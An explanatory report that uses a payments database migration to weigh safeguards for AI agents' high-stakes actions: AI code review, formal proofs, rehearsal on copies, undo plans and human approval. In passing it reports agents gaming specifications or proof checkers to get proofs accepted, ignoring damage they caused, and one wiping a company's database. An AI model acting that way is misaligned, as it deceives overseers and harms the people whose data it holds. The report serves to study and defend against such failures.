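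Both kinds of access would help a reviewer check the payments migration. By searching the company's code, it could find that a billing program reads one of the deleted columns every night, which the script alone doesn't show. It could also run queries like the one about guests, which require permission to read the database but not to change it.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. The lower figure may mean that more of the comments on AI-written code were wrong, but authors also ignore correct comments about minor problems. Neither figure measures how many faults the reviewer missed.

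Even experts find the comments hard to judge. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) described dismissing a comment, then discovering after an hour of investigation that it was right. Trębacz also warned that people were starting to treat a clean review as proof that code was safe to deploy. An operator that relaxes its other precautions after a clean review could be less safe than before.

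### When a finding is worth reporting

Someone has to spend time on every comment, including the wrong ones. Trębacz and colleagues therefore want the reviewer to report findings that maximise

P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of human checking) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm).

Suppose an engineer who earns $60 an hour needs ten minutes to check a finding, so each check costs $10, and each false alarm costs another $5 in lost trust. If an ordinary bug would cost $50, a finding is worth reporting only when it has at least a 27% chance of being correct. If the bug would cost $100,000, a chance of one in 6,700 is enough.

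OpenAI accepted slightly lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. For a payments migration, the same formula favours reporting almost every suspicion. An operator can use written instructions to set how much the tool reports, from only the most critical and certain problems to as many findings as possible. OpenAI already has the opposite priority when it trains models to write code, where it uses automated checks designed to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they are over-sensitive.

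Reporting every suspicion to a person would soon become expensive, since one ten-minute human check costs twice the migration's whole compute budget. The reviewer should therefore first test its suspicions by running code or queries, and report only those it can't settle.

### More compute for the reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues tested how much compute review needs by giving the newer reviewer different inference budgets on a set of faults that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The newer reviewer caught a large share of the serious faults even with a small fraction of the tokens that the code's author had used. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence a better guide to its accuracy.

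The reviewer consistently found a smaller share of the known faults in AI-written code than in human-written code, and its recall on AI-written code fell faster as the budget shrank. OpenAI suggests that AI-written code may be harder to check. Using the same underlying model to write and review the code may also matter. Whatever the cause, an operator shouldn't cut the compute used to review a script that an agent wrote.

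The experiment can't show whether a very large budget would find more faults, because it counted only known faults. Any new finding from the reviewer would have needed checking by hand.

Other results suggest that the kind of checking matters as well as the amount. Fuzzers run software on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 examine projects that fuzzers had already tested for millions of hours of processor time. The model found severe vulnerabilities that years of fuzzing had missed, some of them decades old. An operator whose tests have stopped finding anything may therefore do better to try a different method than to run more of the same tests.

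Changing the task can also help the same model find more bugs. Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) quotes a statement from Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain. The company reported that leading models often missed bugs in ordinary review but found them when asked for a mathematical proof that the code was correct. This is one company's experience, not a controlled comparison. But a proof has to cover every case, so the model has less opportunity to skip the difficult ones.

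*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) compared AI tools such as Codex and Claude Code with human reviewers of the same pull requests, and found that the AI reviews often focused on different aspects of the code from the human ones. A short review by an engineer might therefore add more than another AI review.

The compute a review needs varies with the code. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 465 AI-written pull requests. Four AI reviewers examined each one, and another agent then fixed the problems they raised. A score for the quality of the existing code predicted how many tokens the reviews and fixes used, so an operator could use such a score to set a review budget in advance.

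When AI reviewers work at a large scale, people can't keep up with their findings. Claude Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Experts assessed 1,752 of those it had rated high or critical. According to Anthropic, 90.6% of these were real, and 62.4% were in fact high or critical. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reported that by 22 May 2026, outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 of the candidates and 97 fixes had reached the projects. Concentrating compute on a few high-stakes actions largely avoids this problem, since an engineer can review every unresolved finding about a single migration script.

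### How formal verification works

Tests and reviews can find faults, while formal verification can rule out a whole class of them. Verification starts with a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification for every allowed input. Finally, a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones.

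For example, suppose the migration splits each payment of *a* cents into a 3% fee and a remainder. The specification requires the two parts to add up to *a*, for every whole number *a*. One script rounds the fee down to a whole cent and subtracts it from *a* to get the remainder. The proof is one line:

fee + (*a* − fee) = *a*.

Another script calculates 3% and 97% of a payment separately and rounds both down. It correctly splits 100 cents into 3 and 97, but it splits 50 cents into 1 and 48, losing a cent. The script would pass every test that used only whole dollars. An agent that tried to prove it correct would get stuck on the rounding and probably discover the bug.

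Language models are well suited to writing formal proofs because their mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that if a model invents nonsense, the proof checker will reject it and make the model try again. Unlike an ordinary verifier, a proof checker almost never accepts a bad candidate, so an agent can fail thousands of times without weakening the guarantee. The remaining risk is a bug in the checker. Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people discussing new proofs now consider whether a model might have exploited such a bug.

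### What proofs cost

Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software. The usual example is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system) with 8,700 lines of code. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), its proof took 20 person-years to write and is 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. At that rate, one person verifies about 435 lines of code a year.

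Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run part of a library on generated inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these test programs finish normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not try them all.

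The proofs cover the compiled instructions that the processor runs, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the source code correctly. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, with around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of some programs that Claude couldn't prove correct.

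The seL4 proof took 20 person-years for one kernel, compared with a few weeks for 123 libraries, but it establishes much more. It shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification says, whereas a library that never crashes could pass Claude's test even if it always returned the wrong answer. Claude also had existing fuzz tests as a starting point for its specifications, while seL4's developers spent years on theirs.

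Other projects give a better idea of what a difficult proof costs:

- Paraskevopoulou used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a 6,000-line proof about part of a compiler in 94.5 hours. Experts had needed several months for a closely related proof, which the model used as a template.
- Anthropic had a team of agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks. They used about six billion output tokens, which would cost 300,000 dollars at GPT-6 Astra's prices.
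- A developer at Fiducia, a programming-language project, spent about 3,000 dollars over four days on a proof that Claude never finished. After more than 3,000 attempts to get the proof through the checker, five intermediate results were still unproved.

Fiducia's experience shows that an unfinished proof guarantees nothing about the steps it leaves out, whereas an extra reviewer usually provides some protection even if it's imperfect. Because operators can't be sure in advance that a given budget will be enough to finish a proof, they should set a limit and decide beforehand what the agent will do if it hits that limit without one.

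The 5 dollars for the payments migration might pay for a proof about one small calculation, but it couldn't cover a project like Fiducia's. A proof costs less per action when many actions share it. If a 3,000-dollar proof covers a migration tool that the company uses 1,000 times, the proof adds 3 dollars to the cost of each migration. The company could build such a tool from a few standard operations, prove each operation safe once, and let agents change the live database only through those operations.

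Writing a proof alongside the program also slows down development. Tweag (2026) found that writing both with a language model was considerably faster than writing both by hand, but no faster than writing the program alone. A company may not think a proof is worth the trouble for ordinary software, but it might for a tool that handles everyone's payments.

### When the specification is wrong

A proof is only as useful as its specification. For example, a script that sets every fee to zero still obeys the rule that the fee and the remainder must add up to the payment. The checker would accept a proof that the script obeys this rule, but the company would lose its record of the fees.

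Experts make this kind of mistake too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems with formal specifications. They judged 80 of the specifications arguably wrong, although CLEVER's creators had accepted every one.

Language models can also change a statement while translating it into formal language. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from a test of such translation. The original statement was that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51, which is false because the right answer is 45. But the model's version required *x* to be a whole number, and no whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. Similarly, if the migration's specification wrongly assumed that every payment has a customer, a proof would not cover guest payments.

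Such errors are common. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, the software accepted 89.5% of an agent's translations of mathematical statements, but only 60.5% of the translations were faithful. In another, language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. An agent rewarded for finished proofs also has an incentive to weaken the specification until a proof is easy.

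People therefore have to review the specification, but they can skip the proof, which greatly reduces the amount of reading. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents in *AlphaProof Code* to prove security properties of the software behind Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust: the specifications and a description of how the processor works. At 200 lines an hour, a person would still need more than three working weeks to read those 26,000 lines. A migration's specification would be much shorter, perhaps a page.

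### When the model leaves something out

A proof applies to a mathematical model of the program and its surroundings, and the real system may behave differently. The proof about fees treats *a* as a whole number of any size. Some databases store whole numbers only up to about 2.1 billion, so a script that multiplies the amount by three would fail on payments above roughly 7.2 million dollars. The proof would still be valid, but only for a database without that limit.

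When a language model writes the mathematical model of a program, it may describe how such programs usually work instead of how this one works. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude to model the part of etcd, a widely used data store, that keeps several computers in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the textbook version of the method. Its model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's own code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on matching the real program.

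Testing the model against the real program catches some of these errors. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) used AI agents to translate functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into a language for computer-checked proofs. Before trying to prove anything, the agents compared each copy with the original on tens of thousands of inputs. An agent that had not written the copy then had to approve the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, covering about 16% of CPython. The project also produced 418 bug reports, and about 55 of those bugs could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

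Verifying compiled programs, as Anthropic and Theorem did, removes another source of error because nobody has to model the programming language, though the processor and operating system still need models. OpenNET lists several things the proofs leave out, including programs that do several things at once, code that loads while the program runs, and faulty hardware. The first omission would be serious for the payments migration because a database that serves thousands of customers does many things at once.

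Some actions have no precise definition of success. Suppose an agent has to email customers about a payment error. A program can check that each email goes to the right address and states the right amount, but nobody can write a formula for whether the apology is sincere enough or whether the wording will start a panic. Keles compares software to a car. An engineer can specify what the engine must do, as with a database, but the seat, like a user interface, depends on taste and on what people want. Keles therefore recommends naming the verified properties of a program instead of calling the program "formally verified".

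### Testing and proof for the payments migration

The migration includes all three kinds of requirement. Some are easy to test, some are possible to prove, and some have no formal check.

| Requirement | Can the operator test it? | Can the operator prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment keeps its amount and its customer | Yes, by comparing every payment before and after | Yes, for any payment the database could hold |
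| No payment disappears or appears twice | Yes, by comparing payment numbers in the old and new tables | Yes, if the model includes the database's rules for duplicates and missing values |
| Payments made during the migration survive | Partly, by making payments during a trial run | Possibly, but it needs a model of how the database handles simultaneous changes |
| Customers don't have to wait too long | Partly, by timing a trial run | Not in practice, because it depends on the hardware and on traffic |
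| Other programs keep working | Yes, for programs the company knows about | Only for known programs with a formal model |
| Old records keep their meaning | Only if someone knows what they mean | Only if someone knows what they mean |
| Splitting the table is a good idea | No | No |

For amounts and customers, an exhaustive comparison is a better use of compute than a proof. An ordinary database query can compare even 10 million payments without using tokens on each one. Because it covers every payment, it is as strong as a proof for this one migration, provided that it finishes before the change becomes final. It also has to compare the amount and customer of each payment, because checking only the total would miss a script that swapped two customers' payments.

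A proof is more useful for code that keeps running afterwards, such as the program that will split each new payment into a fee and a remainder. It can cover all future payments, while a query can check only payments that already exist.

The meaning of old records is harder to protect. Suppose that, until 2021, staff recorded refunds as negative payments without documenting the practice. A script might preserve every number while the new billing program treats those refunds as errors. No test or specification would include the rule unless someone remembered it. A reviewer with access to the database might notice the negative amounts and ask about them, which is a good reason to tell it to report even weak suspicions.

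If the operator has spent 60 cents on three judges, it has 4.40 dollars left. At the earlier prices, a reviewer that reads 100,000 tokens of the company's code and writes 20,000 tokens of analysis and queries costs about 2 dollars, plus a little for rereading its own work. The operator could spend much of the rest checking the requirements. It could ask another model to invent a script that satisfies every written rule but would still harm the company, such as one that sets every fee to zero. Since models miss many faulty specifications, someone who knows the payments business should also read the page of rules before the agent starts.

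## Rehearsal, undo and human review

A database migration script can pass every test and review and still contain a fault that nobody thought to look for. A company can limit the harm by running the script on a copy of the database first, keeping a way to reverse the change, or having a person decide whether to go ahead.

### Rehearsing on a copy

In a rehearsal, a faulty script damages only the copy. Copying a large database in full is slow, but some database companies now offer branches, which start out sharing the original's stored data and copy only the parts that change. *BranchBench* (2026) describes how the company Neon does this. At Neon, agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back changes 50 times as often, according to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025). *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that many systems still take seconds or minutes to create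 a branch. That delay hardly matters for one migration, but it would slow down an agent trying thousands of versions.

The agent also has to look at what changed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted, and it can restore the files to an earlier state.

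The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for it. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal. For example, it saw that a deployment script had deleted the source folder and assumed this was part of deployment. The user could still reject those changes, because YoloFS had not yet made them final. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, and an unexpected deletion would be harder to spot in a large project.

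When a company can't copy its whole system, it can rehearse repairs in a simplified replica. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for a test social network, using stand-ins for each service that replayed the last five minutes of measurements. They caused five kinds of fault, 100 times each. When a language model carried out its repairs directly, it degraded 25.6% of the services that had been working. With the rehearsal and a rule that sent risky repairs to people, it degraded 5.2%. The rehearsal took about 8 seconds per action.

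The rehearsal accounts for only part of the reduction in damage. Restricting the model to five types of repair had already lowered the damage to 14.2%, and the full system sent 35% of actions to people. The replica simulated only the next 60 seconds, so it would miss a failure that took an hour to develop. It also can't show that the agent has misdiagnosed the problem, because a harmless repair to the wrong service looks safe.

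For the payments migration, extra compute allows more varied rehearsals. If three judges and a reviewer have used $2.60 of the $5, the remaining $2.40 covers 48 ordinary steps at 5 cents each. The agent could run the script once normally, once with an interruption halfway through, and once while another program adds payments, then compare every payment with the original. The operator has to disconnect the copy from outside services first, or a rehearsal might send real emails or charge real cards.

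More tokens can't make the copy behave exactly like the live system. Yesterday's data doesn't include unusual payments that arrive tomorrow, and a branch that no customers are using doesn't show how long customers would have to wait.

### Predicting the outcome with a model

Some actions are hard to rehearse because they depend on people or on another company's systems. An agent can instead use a model to predict what would happen. Researchers call a model used this way a world model.

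Predictions seem to help much less than real outcomes. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested three open models on 1,590 decisions in a text-based household game, where a planning program could work out the best action. At each decision, a model rated four possible actions. The models chose correctly 8 to 11 percentage points more often when they saw the true result of each action, but their accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points when they saw their own predictions.

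The most useful information was whether an action would work at all, and the models either already had it or predicted it wrongly. Llama-3.1-8B predicted success for 86% of the actions that would fail. Its accuracy rose by 5 points when it received predictions from Qwen3.8-27B, a larger model that had information Llama lacked.

Over whole games, Qwen's own predictions did help, raising its success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%. But about two thirds of the objects it predicted weren't there, and a note listing only what the model had already seen produced two thirds of the gain. The predictions therefore seem to have worked mainly as reminders. An agent that predicts the outcome of its own migration will probably get a similar benefit, but testing the migration on a branch can give it new information.

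Predicting a computer's screen has similar limits. In *Computer-Using World Model*, Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to draw the screen that would follow each action in Microsoft Office. These pictures raised GPT-4o's task score only from 0.456 to 0.472. Adding a written prediction to the picture lowered the scores of all four agents tested, perhaps because the text and picture sometimes conflicted. A correct picture can also leave out important information. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) notes that a saved file and an unsaved one may differ on screen by a single character in the title bar.

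Other people's behaviour is especially hard to predict. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested plans for Diplomacy, a board game in which all players move at once. When a language model had to guess the other players' moves, plans looked more successful in its simulation than they were in the real game. An agent that simulates customers' reactions to an email about a payment error might be overconfident in the same way.

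Looking further ahead takes much more compute. With four possible actions at each step, an agent needs four predictions to look one step ahead and 1,364 to explore every path five steps ahead. Prediction errors also build up. If each prediction is right 90% of the time, independently, all five predictions along a path are right only 59% of the time.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) has a model describe an action's immediate effect and likely long-term consequences, without simulating every step. The system then compares both with written safety rules. For example, an agent might fix its current problem by changing the version of Python that the operating system relies on, which later breaks other programs. The system scored over 97.6% for safety on two sets of tests. This score measures how safely the agents behaved, so it doesn't show how accurate the predictions were. Still,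 a prediction can help just by reminding the agent of a known danger before it acts.

### Making the action reversible

An undo plan leaves the chance of a mistake unchanged but makes the mistake less costly. Suppose 0.55% of the scripts that pass the checks are unsafe, as in the earlier example, and an unsafe script costs the company 1 million dollars. The expected loss is 5,500 dollars per migration. Now suppose the company can restore the data 95% of the time, at a cost of 20,000 dollars in lost business. An unsafe script then costs on average

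0.95 × 20,000 + 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 69,000 dollars,

and the expected loss falls to about 380 dollars. This is a bigger reduction than the company would get from the closer checking in the earlier example, which cut the share of unsafe scripts to 0.06% and would leave an expected loss of 600 dollars. With both, the expected loss is about 41 dollars.

Undoing changes inside a sandbox is now very fast. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that records only what has changed since the last saved state, in both files and running programs. Saving a state takes about 11 milliseconds and happens while the agent is waiting for its model. Restoring one takes about 2 milliseconds. Two existing sandboxes took between 0.4 and 1.1 seconds for each operation.

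*Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that software can always delete the latest part of an agent's record, but can only partly reverse the agent's effects on the world. Some actions have an exact opposite, such as renaming a file back. Others need a compensating action, such as a refund. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that undo agents' actions. SagaLLM plans a compensating action for each step before the work starts and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a list of the actions it has taken, and a separate agent reverses them.

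*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works. Ways to undo outside effects, such as payments, were even rarer.

A careless rollback can cause new harm. If an agent sends a payment and then returns to a state saved before it did so, it may send the payment again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that researchers have demonstrated such double payments. To prevent them, the system needs a separate record of everything it has sent out, which the rollback must not erase.

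Real agents' mistakes are often permanent. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports with a known outcome, the harm was permanent in 40%, took substantial effort to repair in 29% and was easy to repair in 31%. People may be more likely to report the worst cases, so the 40% figure is probably higher than the true rate of permanent mistakes.

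Backups also have to be out of the agent's reach. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database because both were on the same storage volume, and the hosting company Railway asked for no confirmation before deleting it, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. An article in the AI Incident Database (2026) reports that Railway's help led to a good outcome, but a company can't count on its supplier for such help.

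For the payments migration, the agent can use extra compute to write and test an undo script. It would run the migration on a branch, reverse it, and check that every payment matches the original. Compute can't retrieve information that has already left the company or undo an agent's reading of a password. Zhong and colleagues therefore have YoloFS ask the user before an agent reads sensitive files.

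Cai and colleagues combine reversibility with the results of rehearsal. If *B* is an action's predicted damage, *B*ₘₐₓ is the largest predicted damage among the proposed actions, and *r* is how easily people can undo that type of action, from 0 to 1, then their confidence in a rollback is

1 − (*B*/*B*ₘₐₓ)(1 − *r*).

Actions that score at least 0.6 run automatically, and people review the rest. Restarting a service has an *r* of 0.10, so it runs automatically only if its predicted damage is at most 44% of the worst proposal's. Restoring an earlier configuration has an *r* of 0.90, so it always runs automatically, even when it is the worst proposal. The formula compares proposals only with one another, so its scores don't show when all of them are dangerous. An operator with a payments database should measure the damage on an absolute scale, such as dollars.

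### Staged release and delay

An undo plan is useful only if someone notices the problem in time. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

Undoing a migration also gets harder as time passes. If the company takes 1,000 payments an hour and discovers a fault after six hours, restoring the old database would erase the records of 6,000 payments. The company can avoid this by writing each new payment to both the old and new tables until it trusts the new one.

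A staged release limits how much goes wrong before anyone notices. The company might move 1% of its customers to the new table first, so that a fault can directly harm only those customers. But a small first stage can miss rare faults. If a fault corrupts one payment in 10,000 at random, a stage with 10,000 payments has a 63% chance of containing a corrupted one, and a stage with 30,000 has a 95% chance.

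Delaying an action that nobody can undo gives people time to cancel it. The company could hold the email about a payment error for an hour before sending it. Waiting takes no tokens, though the company could use extra compute during that hour to run another check. A delay also holds up the action, so a long one suits an email better than an urgent repair.

### How often people catch dangerous actions

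Human review can miss dangerous actions because people approve most of what agents ask for. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an August 2026 study of 1,053 paid testers. They worked in a coding environment made for the study and knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

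The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check stopped 89% of the same commands.

The setting was artificial, and the testers had no code or data of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the study to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts in its product, and it advertises that teams produce more work with the automated check. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, such as the payments migration.

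Other evidence also suggests that people's attention fades. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI-written code. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The AI-written code may have improved, in which case some of the extra trust was reasonable.

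People are more critical of whole plans than of single actions. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most single actions are harmless, and people reject plans for reasons other than safety, so the gap doesn't only reflect how carefully people review. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that prompts for single commands usually give people the least information, often just the command on one line. For example, a prompt to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run.

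*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions because of fatigue and deadlines rather than growing trust. For the payments migration, an operator should therefore ask a reviewer for one decision about the whole plan, without first asking them to approve fifty routine commands.

### The price of human attention

The migration's 5 dollars pays for five minutes of an engineer's time at 60 dollars an hour, or two and a half at 120. At 250 words a minute, an engineer can read about 1,250 words in five minutes. At the earlier prices, the same 5 dollars would pay for a model to read 500,000 tokens, or roughly 375,000 words. The model should therefore do most of the reading and leave the engineer with about a page.

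The content of that page makes a large difference. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or refused actions proposed by an agent. Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's rules. In one case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the file it proposed to send contained the individual invoices. The last column of the table gives the cost of a decision of median length at 60 dollars an hour.

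| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time | Cost of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27 cents |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 39 cents |
| Details, the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 64 cents |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 55 cents |

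Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The organised display may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the display than with the log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

These volunteers did far better than Anthropic's testers, probably in part because half of the actions they saw were unsafe. Dangerous actions are rare in ordinary work, and a reviewer who has never seen one may stop checking for them.

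Reviewing everything would also be expensive. A company whose agents take 100,000 steps at 5 cents each pays $5,000 for compute. If a person spent 16.3 seconds on every step, the reviews would take about 450 hours and cost $27,000. Spending five minutes on each of the 100 most dangerous steps would cost $500, or 10% of the compute bill. If those steps also get a hundredfold compute budget, the two measures together add about 20% to the original bill. These figures leave out the time people lose when an agent interrupts their other work.

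### Preparing the case for the reviewer

Extra compute can improve the reviewer's decision by gathering the evidence in advance. For the payments migration, the page could contain:

- The company's original instructions, word for word, and the exact script that will run.
- The results of the rehearsals, such as how many payments changed and how long the new table was unavailable.
- The strongest remaining objection, such as the unexplained negative payments from before 2021.
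- How the company would undo the migration, how long that would take, and what it couldn't recover.

Most of the page's content comes from work the operator has already paid for, so writing it adds only a few cents. The reviewer can then spend the five minutes on questions the models can't answer, such as what the negative payments mean.

A clear page can also mislead reviewers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster but weren't meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

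More checking by the reviewer doesn't guarantee a better decision. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents by running tests and inspecting outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden fault. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding faults varied widely. A model could help by stating which test result would show that the script is unsafe and running that test before the review.

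The facts on the page should come from the database and its logs, not the agent's account of its own work. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that follows this rule by recording each action and tracing the source of each file's contents. It flagged 107 of 120 rule-breaking actions, missed seven and marked six as having too little evidence to judge. It made no further calls to a language model, so this part of the case takes almost no extra compute. The page should link each statement to the record behind it and show where evidence is missing, so the reviewer can check the doubtful points.

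The operator can also measure its reviewers' attention by occasionally adding harmless imitations of dangerous scripts to their queue, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many they refuse. If the reviewers approve most of these imitations, the operator should shorten the queue or bring in new reviewers before relying on their approval for a real migration.
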